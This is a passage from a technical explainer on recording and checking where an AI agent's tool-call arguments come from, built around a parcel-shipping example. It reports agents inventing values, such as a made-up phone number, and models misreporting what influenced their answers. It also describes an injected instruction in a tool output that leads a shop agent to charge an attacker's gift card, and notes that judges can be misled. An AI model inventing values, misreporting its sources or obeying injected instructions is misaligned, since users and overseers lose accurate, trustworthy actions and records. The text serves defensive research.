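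These tests used one claim per hand-off, while a real task might involve dozens of arguments. They also covered facts in written answers rather than values in tool calls, so the error rates may differ for agents. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but developers often give parts of a task to cheaper models.

In the lamp example, the harness could attach this entry to any note that mentions the phone number, so that a second agent's record can point back to the original call:

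```json
{"value": "555-0134", "label": "invented", "record": "call_7f3/phone"}
```

### Which arguments to record in full

Matching takes so little computation that every argument can be given a label. Saved quotations, like declared reasons, are most useful where a mistake could do harm or be hard to undo, as with a payment amount or the path of a file to be deleted.

The Model Context Protocol's tool annotations can help with this choice, since they indicate whether a tool only reads data and whether its changes may be destructive. But annotations can be false, so the harness should use them only from servers it trusts. A read-only tool can also mislead people, as in the earlier factory example, so the harness should keep a full record of identifiers even for a simple lookup.

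The record for the lamp call is about 1.7 kilobytes, roughly seven times the size of the ordinary log line, so a million such records would need about 1.7 gigabytes. The messages and tool returns usually take up more space than the records, so the harness should store each one once and let many records point to it. It should do the same with schemas.

Having a model assign labels costs more than storing them. Jiao and colleagues paid $11.30 per 1,000 scenarios when Opus wrote the summary and label, and $1.40 when gpt-5-mini did. The cheaper model recognised all 100 weak sources, so an expensive model isn't always necessary. These prices are for groups of five web pages, so a long agent run could cost much more to label.

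### Personal data and retention

The lamp record contains Dana's name and a phone number that may belong to a stranger, and neither person agreed to use the assistant. Quoting the sources creates more copies of personal data. The harness can reduce the copying by leaving out `text` and storing only the position of each source. The user's words then stay in one place, where the company can control access to them and delete them. However, the stored position is useless once the source is gone.

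*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends keeping sensitive content out of a shared log and storing only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, called a hash. Anyone who later receives the content can recompute its hash and check that nobody has changed it. But a hash alone doesn't protect short values. For example, a computer can quickly hash all ten million possible seven-digit phone numbers and see which one matches. To prevent this, the harness can add a long random number to the value before computing the hash, keep that number secret and delete it when it deletes the value.

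*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that can delete personal data without breaking its permanent log. It encrypts the content of each log entry. When the retention period ends, it clears this content but keeps the rest of the entry and logs the deletion. If the lamp call were logged this way, the log could still show after the deletion that the phone number was labelled `invented`, but nobody could check whether the label was right. A company should therefore keep the sources for as long as it expects complaints or investigations, or longer if the law requires it.

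### Detecting changes and missing entries

The system in *aiAuthZ* also connects its entries in a hash chain. The hash of entry *n* depends on the previous hash, the entry's number and its contents:

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, contentsₙ)

If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches and the check reports a break. The hashed contents include hashes of the personal data but not the encrypted data itself, so the system can delete that data without breaking the chain.

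This takes little software. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that uses a text file with one entry per line and a program that finds the first mismatch. Even so, Wang and colleagues found no mention of such protection in the descriptions of the agent-tracing systems they surveyed.

Someone with full control of the log could still rewrite every entry and compute new hashes. To detect this, the operator can regularly save the latest hash where the people who run the log can't change it.

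A hash chain also can't detect an entry the harness never wrote. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the harness's own log detected none, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28. In the lamp example, the courier's records could confirm which six values arrived, but not where they came from. An outside log could help check the origins only if it also received the user's messages and the tool returns, which would put more personal data in another place.

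Special hardware can reduce how much an outsider has to trust the operator. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, promotes an open-source project called cMCP, which checks tool calls in a protected part of the processor and produces a signed record that lets an outsider verify which code ran and which rules it applied. The signature doesn't yet cover what happens on the tool's server. Siddique also notes that attackers with physical access to a machine have extracted signing keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

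A signature or hash chain does not make a label correct, so if the harness logs a false declaration without checking it, the error will be preserved in the log.

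## Checking labels and acting on them before the call runs

After the model writes a call, the harness can check its values and labels before the tool runs. It can then let the call through, ask the user to confirm the values, or ask for the correct one. A second model can help check, but it tends to reject correct values when it isn't given their source, so a harness that stopped at every warning would interrupt users too often.

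### What a judge sees

Code can confirm that A-4471 is in the contacts entry or that 0 is the schema's default. Developers give a judge model the questions code can't decide, such as whether "express" is a sensible choice for "arrives by Friday", or whether a phone number in the contacts lookup belongs to Dana or to the courier's helpline.

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the judge receives the user's request, the most recent tool calls and their returns, a description of the tool and the argument, and the proposed value. It answers the question "Is this the correct value for this parameter, given the question?" with a score from 0 to 1. When the judge is an ordinary language model, the score is the probability that its reply begins with "Yes". Software accepts the value if the score is above a chosen threshold.

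The judge usually gets a shortened copy of the conversation. Ma and colleagues keep only the last few steps and the first 1,000 characters of each tool return. This is realistic, because commercial agent software also shortens old tool outputs to save space. In the earlier car rental example, this shortening removed the source of a correct identifier.

### Correct values that judges reject

Ma and colleagues wanted to know whether judges treat all correct values alike. They tested five language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and two scoring models, CLM and Jev, which return a probability instead of text. The arguments came from three benchmarks:

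- FC-RewardBench has 630 single requests, each with a correct call and a wrong call that a real model made. Nothing in these requests is long enough to need cutting.
- ComplexFuncBench has tasks of several steps with long tool returns. Its wrong calls come from runs by 30 models.
- FinTrace has financial queries. The researchers made its wrong calls themselves, for example by moving a date by one to three years.

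A single threshold would have been unfair, because judges use the scale very differently. On ComplexFuncBench, one judge accepted 80% of the correct values at a threshold of 0.002, while another needed 0.631 to do the same. Ma and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each judge and benchmark, at the score where the judge accepted 80% of all correct values. They then compared values that appear in the judge's copy of the conversation with values that reached the call on another derivation path, such as a schema default:

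Gap(path) = *A*(visible) − *A*(path)

*A* is the share of a path's correct values that the judge accepts. A gap of 20 points means that this share is 20 percentage points lower for that path than for correct values the judge can see. The table gives the gap for the most important path in each benchmark.

| Judge | Schema defaults (FC-RewardBench) | Source cut from the judge's copy (ComplexFuncBench) | No matching text anywhere (FinTrace) |
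|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 31.9 | 66.6 | 28.3 |
| Jev | 20.3 | 59.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 76.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.4 | 74.9 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.0 | 57.1 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 | 56.0 | 23.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.5 | 80.5 | 32.5 |

The gaps in the middle column are large because the judge can't confirm an identifier that was removed from its input. The gaps for defaults, from 14 to 51 points, are more surprising because the default is printed in the schema, which the judge receives. Qwen3.8-27B accepted 87% of the correct values visible in the request but only 51% of the correct defaults. This lower acceptance rate wasn't justified, since defaults were correct about as often as visible values (77% against 75%). On FinTrace, there was some reason to accept fewer values without matching text, since only 45% of them were correct, against 97.5% of the visible ones.

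In one FC-RewardBench request, a user asks for the details of Adriel's internships without naming an organisation. The correct value for the organisation is the schema's default, "Not specified". All four judges that Ma and colleagues examined on this example scored this value below their thresholds, even with an extra line repeating the default and stating that the request didn't mention the argument. The insured value of 0 in the lamp example is the same kind of value, so a judge might well flag it.

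In a further experiment, the four judges tested tended to choose a wrong value they could see when the right one was cut off, although a judge that lacks information should become unsure. In 257 requests, the researchers moved one value from the user's message into an earlier tool return with eight entries, and the request described which entry was right. The right entry came second in one version and last in the other, where it fell after the 1,000-character cut while a wrong entry stayed in view.

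Ma and colleagues measure this with AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct value above a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect judge gets 100 and random guessing gets 50. The judges' AUROC was between 92 and nearly 100 when the right entry was visible, but between 40 and 49 when it was hidden. With the entry still hidden, it was between 27 and 40 when correct values were compared only with the wrong value still in view. Three of the judges could read the uncut history, and their AUROC rose to at least 98 when they did.

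Giving judges the full history would help when a source has been cut, but it doesn't help with values that the model had to work out. On ComplexFuncBench values with no matching text, the full history improved none of the three judges and lowered Qwen3-8B's AUROC by 14 points.

Showing the judge a matching passage can also lead it to accept a wrong value. The researchers took 59 wrong values that happened to occur somewhere in the history and added the text around each occurrence. Three judges then each accepted between 28 and 49 of them, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted two. A matching program collects this kind of passage, so a weak judge might accept the courier's helpline number as Dana's.

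### Working out the expected value first

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy called DeRef. A separate model, the deriver, receives the full history, the schema and the name of the tool the agent is about to call, but not the proposed value. For each argument, it writes up to three sentences on what the value should be and where it comes from, or writes that the context doesn't determine it. The judge then reads this note along with its usual shortened input and scores the proposed value.

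For `deliver_by`, the deriver could derive 2026-12-11, since the user said "Friday" on Monday, December 7. For `phone`, it should report that nothing in the context gives Dana's number. It can't produce a justification for 555-0134 because it is never given that number.

The table gives the AUROC of the four judges in the main experiments before and after they received the note.

| Judge | FC-RewardBench | ComplexFuncBench | FinTrace |
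|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 72.5 → 89.6 | 63.4 → 85.6 | 83.4 → 89.1 |
| Jev | 90.8 → 93.3 | 75.0 → 88.7 | 89.1 → 93.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.8 → 89.5 | 66.8 → 83.1 | 85.2 → 92.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 92.0 → 93.4 | 78.9 → 95.1 | 89.3 → 92.3 |

In the test with the hidden source, all four judges' scores rose to at least 98.4. The judges also accepted 73–86% of the correct schema defaults, up from 51–66%. The improvement for inferred values is less certain. On ComplexFuncBench, the judges became much better at distinguishing correct from incorrect values that had no matching text, but on FinTrace this ability hardly changed. Judges are most needed for these values, since code can already check many of the others.

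The deriver works without seeing the proposed value, which reduces errors. When the researchers showed it the value, it named a wrong value as the expected one for 6.6% of the wrong arguments in ComplexFuncBench, up from 1.1%. Qwen3.8-27B, reading the resulting notes, accepted 18.4% of the wrong values instead of 8.6%. Most of the mistakes Ma and colleagues looked at were near misses, such as a date one day off.

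As the judge, Qwen3.8-27B scored 95.1 on ComplexFuncBench with the shortened history and the note but no reasoning of its own, compared with 90.3 when it read the full history and reasoned before answering. The deriver had to reason, though, and took about seven seconds for each ComplexFuncBench argument, while the judge took about a tenth of a second. A developer could save money by using DeRef only for arguments such as addresses and payment amounts.

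The method can also fail when a note is wrong. Ma and colleagues replaced the value in some notes with a wrong one and left the rest of the text unchanged. On the two benchmarks with real models' mistakes, the judges accepted between 20 and 58 percentage points more of the wrong values. A mistaken deriver, or a web page written to mislead it, could therefore get a bad value through. They recommend saving each note with the judge's score and sending high-stakes calls to a person or to a check that doesn't depend on the judge. They didn't test the largest commercial models as judges, so stronger judges may have smaller gaps or resist bad notes better.

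### Checking the whole action

Correct values can still add up to an action the user didn't want. ProvenanceGuard, the system by She and colleagues, checks a proposed call in three stages and stops at the first failure:

1. Is the tool relevant to the step the agent says it is carrying out?
2. Is there evidence for each argument that should come from the context, and do the arguments together suit the step?
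3. Does the context allow only one reasonable action?

In the third stage, the checking model isn't shown the proposed call, for much the same reason that DeRef hides the value. If the contacts lookup had returned two people called Dana, the second stage would find evidence for A-4471 and pass it. The third stage should find that the other Dana's address fits the request equally well, so the assistant would have to ask the user.

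Eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the checking in tests of ProvenanceGuard. For comparison, the same models judged each action in a single step, using a definition of misalignment. One set of runs came from Agent-SafetyBench and mostly involved requests with missing details. The other came from WorkBench, a collection of office tasks.

| | Single judgement | ProvenanceGuard |
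|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs passed as fine, Agent-SafetyBench (148 runs) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs passed as fine, WorkBench (62 runs) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench (326 runs) | 31.2% | 13.0% |
| Properly aligned runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench (34 runs) | 10.9% | 14.5% |

Part of the gain came from asking the models better questions. With all the provenance criteria in a single prompt, the models missed only 14.7% of the misaligned runs in Agent-SafetyBench. But they also interrupted 36.8% of the successful WorkBench runs, more than they did with the simple judgement. Splitting the work into stages reduced the interruptions.

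Strong models gained less. On WorkBench, GPT-5 missed 2.3% of the misaligned runs with the single judgement and 7.4% with ProvenanceGuard, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did worse. For GPT-5, ProvenanceGuard led to about three more missed runs out of 62, but about 104 fewer interruptions in 326 successful runs. That trade would suit an assistant that orders stationery but not one that pays suppliers. The last row of the table has too few runs to show whether ProvenanceGuard interrupts properly aligned work more often.

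ProvenanceGuard skips tools that only read data, which saves time but would let through the invented identifier in the earlier factory example. It also relies on the agent's own plan, so it can approve a call that fits a mistaken plan. In the tests, GPT-5 reconstructed these plans afterwards because the benchmarks didn't include them. Checking a run cost about one cent on average with the commercial models, compared with 0.3 cents for the single judgement. The second stage already looks for evidence for each value, so the harness could save that evidence in the log as a candidate source.

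### What a declared label does to a judge

A label such as "phone, from the contacts lookup" may influence a judge even when it is false. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports that all nine open-weight models in its arithmetic tests adopted wrong answers more often when these appeared as a tool's output than when a user supplied them. In one example, a model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, after a calculator has reported 137.

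Models adopted the same wrong number more often when the user introduced it with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is", even though it hadn't come from a tool in either case. The median difference was 17.6 percentage points. The name of the tool had little effect.

There is good reason to keep unchecked declarations away from the judge. Once code has found the value in the cited tool return, the judge can read the surrounding entry instead of the label. Ma and colleagues found that judges follow whatever value their input supports, and a judge that reads `"phone_origin": "tool_return"` is in a similar position to a model that reads "my calculator showed". However, Kawada and Kellis studied models solving problems, and none of these studies tested judges with and without declared labels.

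The harness can check a declared label on an inferred value by having the judge name the value's source without seeing what the agent declared, then comparing the two answers. If the judge first reads the agent's reason for choosing "express", its answer may just follow the agent's.

Even careful reading can't establish where text came from if the agent or an outsider could have written it. Kawada and Kellis suggest adding a cryptographic code to the tool's output and having software check it outside the conversation, using a key that neither the agent nor an outsider has. The tags that PACT checks at run time also partly avoid the problem because the harness attaches them.

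They also found that in logic puzzles, models that had correctly rejected an invalid answer when asked to judge it went on to adopt it in 93% to 100% of cases when it arrived as evidence. A harness should therefore enforce a judge's verdict in code, because an agent that receives the verdict only as advice may use the value anyway.

### How many warnings are right

Even a fairly accurate check produces many false alarms when most values are sound. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 values and 8% of them are invented. A check that catches 90% of invented values and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would give these results:

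| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Not invented | 46 | 874 | 920 |
| Total | 118 | 882 | 1,000 |

Of the 118 flags, 72 are right, or about 61%. If only 2% of the values were invented, just 27% of the same check's flags would be right. A developer who tests a check on equal numbers of good and bad values would therefore greatly overestimate how often its flags will be right in use.

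False alarms also add up within a call. If each sound value has a 5% chance of being flagged and the chances are independent, a call with six sound values has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. A harness that stopped the whole call at any flag would hold up about a quarter of good bookings.

In practice the chances won't be equal, because judges give lower scores to values that aren't visible. Ma and colleagues found that in correct ComplexFuncBench calls containing both visible and non-visible values, the lowest score fell on a non-visible value 70% to 95% of the time, depending on the judge, although such values made up only about half of the arguments. A single threshold for all labels would put most false alarms on defaults and looked-up identifiers.

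The easiest remedy is to run the exact checks first. If code could confirm 700 of the 920 sound values by finding them in the source they point to, only 220 sound values would be left for the judge to check. It would wrongly flag 11 of these, and about 87% of all flags would be right. This assumes that no invented value passes the code's check by chance, so the code should search only the field that the label cites, not the whole transcript.

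### Deciding whether to ask

A flag is a reason to consider asking, but whether to ask also depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that a value is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *q* the cost of a question, including the user's time and the delay. If the user's answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask when

*p* × *L* > *q*.

Suppose the check has flagged the phone number in a `ship_parcel` call, so there is a 61% chance that the number is invented. An invented number is almost certainly wrong. If couriers call the number for one parcel in five, and a wrong number then costs $20 for a second delivery, the average loss from a wrong number is $4. The expected loss is therefore 0.61 × $4 = $2.44. If a question costs the user the equivalent of $1, the assistant should ask, because the expected loss is higher.

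For `service`, suppose there is a 10% chance that the user would have preferred standard post, which costs $6 less and might also arrive by Friday. The expected loss is $0.60, which is too little to justify asking the user. If express cost $40 more, the expected loss would be $4 and the assistant should ask.

A third option is a confirmation screen, which takes less effort than an open question, but people often click "Confirm" without reading everything. Suppose it costs $0.25 and catches half the errors.

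| Argument | Proceed | Show for confirmation | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `phone` | $2.44 | $1.47 | $1.00 |
| `service` | $0.60 | $0.55 | $1.00 |

Confirmation works badly for the phone number because half of the wrong numbers would still get through. For the delivery service, confirming is slightly better than proceeding, but the difference is too small to matter. If the assistant is going to ask for the phone number anyway, it can mention express delivery in the same message with almost no extra effort. If the schema makes the phone number optional, leaving it out may be better than proceeding, confirming or asking.

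Payments need stricter treatment under the same rule. If a wrong account would cost the user $1,700, a 0.1% chance of error gives an expected loss of $1.70, so the assistant should ask even though the value is almost certainly right. An unflagged phone number in the example above has about a 0.9% chance of being invented, but the expected loss is less than four cents.

These amounts are guesses, and a company would have to estimate its own. It could find *p* for each argument and label by checking a sample of past calls, and *L* from refunds and complaints. The cost of a question is harder to measure because it rises as users lose patience. Users also learn to answer without thinking when an assistant asks about everything, and HiL-Bench penalises irrelevant questions for a similar reason.

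### Which question to ask, and when

When a request leaves several things open, the assistant has to choose among possible questions. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, describe SAGE-Agent, which does this by calculating how much each answer would narrow down the possible calls. A language model first proposes several candidate calls and marks unknown arguments. Each candidate *c* gets a weight π(*c*), which is lower the more possible values its unknown arguments have. The value of a question is

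EVPI = *E*[max π(*c*) after the answer] − max π(*c*) now,

where *E* is the average over the possible answers. EVPI stands for the expected value of perfect information.

Suppose the lookup returned two people called Dana and two delivery services could meet the deadline. That gives four candidate calls with a weight of 0.25 each. An answer about either the person or the service would leave two candidates with a weight of 0.5 each, so each question is worth 0.25. SAGE-Agent subtracts a penalty from a question's value for each time it has already asked about the same argument. It stops asking when the best remaining question is worth less than a set fraction of the leading candidate's weight.

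On requests with missing details, SAGE-Agent with GPT-4o got 59.7% of the tool calls right and asked 1.39 questions per task. GPT-4o with an ordinary tool for asking questions got 42.9% right and asked 2.68. The best of the other methods, which gave the agent extra information from the schema, got 55.7% right and asked 2.56. SAGE-Agent's main benefit over a good prompt is therefore that it asks fewer questions. But it still asked an average of 1.08 questions on requests that already contained everything it needed. GPT-4o is now an old model and a language model played the user, so current agents may behave differently with real people.

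In the lamp example, the method rates the question about Dana and the question about the service as equally valuable, though sending the lamp to the wrong person would usually be worse than paying a few dollars too much. Suri and colleagues' formula doesn't account for how bad a particular mistake would be. A developer could add this by scoring each question by the expected loss it would prevent, which would combine their method with the rule above.

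Their formula also ignores how much of the task the agent has already done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of timing by removing a detail from a task and supplying it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of actions. They counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. The table shows the results on MCP-Atlas, the benchmark of varied tool calls mentioned earlier.

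| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| An input, such as which data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |

Answers about a missing goal lost their value almost at once, while answers about an input lost theirs more gradually. The figures come from only 18 and 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. On software tasks, answers still helped late in the run. Supplying the goal 90% of the way through raised success from 46% to 71%. Only some of the results support the warning in Gulati and colleagues' summary that late answers are worse than none.

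The observed agents often asked late or not at all. On a set of simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

To allow for timing, the rule can include the share *s* of the loss that an answer could still prevent:

*p* × *L* × *s* > *q*

Gulati and colleagues reason that *s* is at most the share of the work that doesn't yet depend on the missing detail. In the lamp example, asking just before `ship_parcel` is early enough, because nothing has gone out and *s* is close to 1. In a long analysis, a file path the model made up at step 2 may have affected everything by step 30.

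### Tying an approval to the values shown

After the user confirms a call, the harness needs to make sure the tool receives the values the user approved. If the user clicks "Confirm" on a screen that shows standard post, and the model then switches to express because the first attempt failed, a log entry containing only "user confirmed" would make it look as if the user had approved express.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks calls against rules written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify proofs. The system takes confirmations from a trusted screen, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer has agreed. Each confirmation works only once and is tied to the exact proposal and to the version of the stored data it depends on. In the paper's example, a hidden instruction in a tool's output leads a shop's agent to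 try to charge an attacker's gift card for an exchange. LeanGuard blocks the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed it.

For the lamp, suppose that the assistant has asked for Dana's number, received 555-0178 and shown the complete booking. The harness could add this to the record's list of approvals:

```json
{"approval_id": "ok_31", "tool": "ship_parcel",
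 "arguments": {"recipient": "Dana", "address_id": "A-4471",
   "deliver_by": "2026-12-11", "service": "express",
   "insured_value": 0, "phone": "555-0178"},
 "address_shown": "14 Elm Street",
 "source_versions": {"contacts/A-4471": 12},
 "used_by": "call_7f4"}
```

Just before the call runs, code compares its arguments with the approved ones. If any differ, the user has to confirm again. `source_versions` covers the case where someone edits Dana's contacts entry after the click, when A-4471 may point to another street although the argument is the same. The screen should show the street address because few users could judge whether A-4471 is right.

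`used_by` prevents the agent from using one click to pay for two parcels. If the courier's server takes too long to reply, the agent may try again without knowing that the first booking went through. LeanGuard records an approved call before it runs, so the agent can't repeat a single-use operation while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown.

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for shops, airlines and telephone companies. The calls it blocked included 338 attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation. Agents without a guard made at least 33 calls that broke the rules, and agents with LeanGuard made none. Agents completed 72.7% of the tasks without a guard, 68.9% when LeanGuard only reported that it had blocked a call, and 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint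 such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The models have at most 27 billion parameters, and larger ones may need fewer reminders.

Sankar and colleagues also built a search that finds a permitted version of a blocked call, for example by cutting a payment from 70 units to 40 when only 40 remain in the budget. Lean can prove that the new amount obeys the rules, but the user approved 70. The harness should treat the new amount like any other corrected value, labeling it `inferred` and showing it to the user before paying.

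## Training models to mark what they inferred

Training can make a model invent fewer values or ask more questions. But no published study seems to have trained a model to label its tool arguments as user-supplied or inferred and then measured how often the labels were right. The closest evidence comes from models trained to say what their written answers relied on.

Inventing fewer values, asking the user more often and reporting truthfully which values were inferred are separate goals. In the lamp example, a model that learns to ask for Dana's phone number may still wrongly label express delivery `stated`, and learning to label every value correctly may not reduce how often it invents phone numbers.

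### Noticing a gap and asking about it

A model can notice that a value is missing and still make one up. In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3-8B requests that lacked a required value. In its reasoning, the model identified the missing value in 95% of responses, but it asked the user for it in only 65%. One user wanted to set up two-factor authentication but gave no phone number. At the end of its reasoning, the model decided to ask for the number, but it then called the tool with +1234567890.

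To train models to act on such gaps, Lu and colleagues edited recorded agent runs to create five kinds of situation: the model had everything it needed, a value had to come from the user, a value had to come from another tool, no suitable tool existed, or the task was already finished. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good outputs. A model that called the main tool before it had the missing value got no reward. A second reward favoured reasoning that fitted the actual situation better than it fitted a near-identical one, such as the same request with the phone number included.

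On requests with missing values in BFCL, a widely used test of tool calls, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 48.8%. This is evidence that the model got better at asking for missing values, but it doesn't measure how often the model invented them. The study's hallucination scores cover a different mistake, acting as if a suitable tool were available when there is none or only an irrelevant one. When Lu and colleagues rewarded only the task's outcome, accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 45.5% to 53.0%, but the rate of this mistake when no tool was available also rose, from 59.8% to 62.2%. Their full method lowered it to 56.1%.

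Developers can also reward a model directly for asking questions. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) describes training a model on reasoning problems that lack a needed fact. The model gets the largest reward for asking about the fact, a somewhat smaller one for giving a formula with the unknown left as a variable, and the smallest for declining to answer. This may reduce guessing, but it doesn't affect how the model describes the guesses it still makes.

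### Practice conversations with known sources

Tian and colleagues' SAP, whose tags appeared earlier, aims at better arguments. It produces practice conversations in which every required argument has a declared source:

1. A language model reads the tools' documentation and maps the phases that a conversation can go through, such as logging in or finding an order. For each turn, it lists the calls and declares where each required argument should come from.
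2. Software picks a path through this map. A second model then fills in the arguments, writing the values and their sources as two separate records.
3. Each call runs immediately in a simulated service. If it fails, the second model sees the error and tries that call again, which saves the rest of the conversation.
4. Once all the calls work, a third model writes the user's messages. It has to spell out new values, but it refers to earlier ones indirectly, as in "the ID you found earlier".

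To create cases with missing values, the software takes a finished conversation and makes one of the user's messages vague, for example by changing "report.pdf" to "that file". It removes the tool call from that turn and has the assistant ask for the value instead. The user supplies the value in an added turn, and the original call goes ahead. The software replays the new version and keeps it only if the outcome matches the original. Another kind of rewrite hides a tool for one turn.

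Tian and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, SAP-4B, on about 9,000 of these conversations. The table compares its accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks with that of two versions trained on the same amount of data but without part of the method.

| BFCL tasks | Before training | SAP-4B | Without source tags | Without the rewritten cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.5% | 38.0% | 29.5% | 37.0% |
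| Missing values | 15.5% | 24.5% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| Missing tools | 21.0% | 23.0% | 19.5% | 21.0% |
| Long context | 25.5% | 36.0% | 25.5% | 34.5% |
| Average | 22.1% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 28.8% |

The source tags account for most of the improvement. Without them, the practice conversations contained no arguments taken from earlier tool returns, and the gain on long conversations disappeared. The missing-value cases helped less than one might expect, since a model trained without them still improved from 15.5% to 22.5% on requests with missing values.

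These scores are low compared with the 61.4% that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025, averaged on the same tasks. The practice conversations also ran in the benchmark's own simulated services, though with different starting data, so the gains may be smaller with unfamiliar tools. On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark mentioned earlier, the average rose from 32.2% to 35.1%. SAP also used that benchmark's simulators.

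SAP-4B was trained on data built with labels, but Tian and colleagues don't report that it writes labels. In their example conversations, the assistant's calls contain only ordinary arguments, and the labels stay in the separate record. They also don't count invented values before and after training. The results show that the model completes more tasks, which probably means its arguments are better, but they don't show that it can tell a user which arguments it inferred.

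A filter that is too strict could remove the inferences that labels are meant to describe. The checker in *CAST* (2026), another method for training tool-calling agents, treats an argument as hallucinated if it contains anything the user or a tool didn't explicitly provide. When in doubt, it has to "err on the side of caution and flag as hallucinated". In the lamp call, this rule would flag "express" and the default insured value of 0 along with the invented phone number. A model trained under this rule might ask users more questions than they would like, and it would get no practice in telling a reasonable inference from an invention.

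### Testing whether a model knows what it used

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested truthful reporting more directly in *Did the Model Use That?* They gave models factual questions along with a suggested answer, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." Each model had to end its reply with a line reading "RELIED ON:" followed by any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none".

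To test whether the suggestion had mattered, the researchers removed it and asked the question four more times. They classed it as influential if the model had given the suggested answer at first but gave it at most once in the repeats. They classed it as not influential if the model hadn't given the suggested answer at first, or gave it at least three times in the repeats. They excluded cases where the answer came up twice in the repeats.

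They scored the models by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of other suggestions not credited)

A model that always credits the user scores 0.50, and so does a model that never credits the user. Eleven frontier models (the commercial models of leading companies) scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions. The table shows five of them and three small open models, before and after training with Zhou and colleagues' method, CREDIT.

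| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Other suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, before → after | 6% → 68% | 1% → 10% | 0.53 → 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B, before → after | 56% → 74% | 19% → 12% | 0.69 → 0.81 |
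| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before → after | 22% → 75% | 15% → 15% | 0.53 → 0.80 |

Most of the frontier models rarely reported it when a suggestion had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini reported such an influence almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference as when it had, so users could learn very little from its reports.

### How CREDIT creates its training labels

CREDIT uses the removal test to produce training examples without human labelling:

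1. The model answers a question with a piece of outside information in the prompt and writes its "RELIED ON" line.
2. Software removes the information, collects four more answers and determines whether the information was influential.
3. Software replaces only the "RELIED ON" line. If the suggestion changed the answer, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise, the new line is "RELIED ON: none". The reasoning and the answer stay as the model wrote them, even if the answer is wrong.
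4. The model trains on the corrected examples.

Training raised the scores of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90 on a test of 105 questions. The results in the table are a fairer comparison with the frontier models because all the models answered the same 1,708 questions. On those questions, the trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81, still well above GPT-5.5's 0.66.

Other approaches did much worse. Instructing Qwen3-8B to name only information that had changed its answer produced a score of 0.51. Training on the same examples with shuffled labels gave 0.50, so the better result didn't come just from learning to write the line. When Zhou and colleagues instead trained the model to acknowledge the suggestion's influence in its reasoning, the reasoning scored 0.74, but the final statement stayed at 0.50. Getting accurate labels in a log therefore requires training the model on the labels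 themselves.

The hardest cases are those where the answer agrees with the suggestion, because the model may have known the answer anyway. The trained models scored only 0.69 to 0.75 on these cases in the larger set.

### Transfer and remaining errors

CREDIT's training examples covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of information, as these results for Qwen3-8B on the smaller test show.

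| Kind of information | Used in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | Yes | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | Yes | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | Yes | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Data attached to the question | No | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Suggestion from a self-described expert | No | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt | No | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The failure with the system prompt matters for agents because developers usually put their instructions there. Training on too few kinds of information can also lower a model's score on the others. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on user suggestions alone, its score for tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit either the user or no source.

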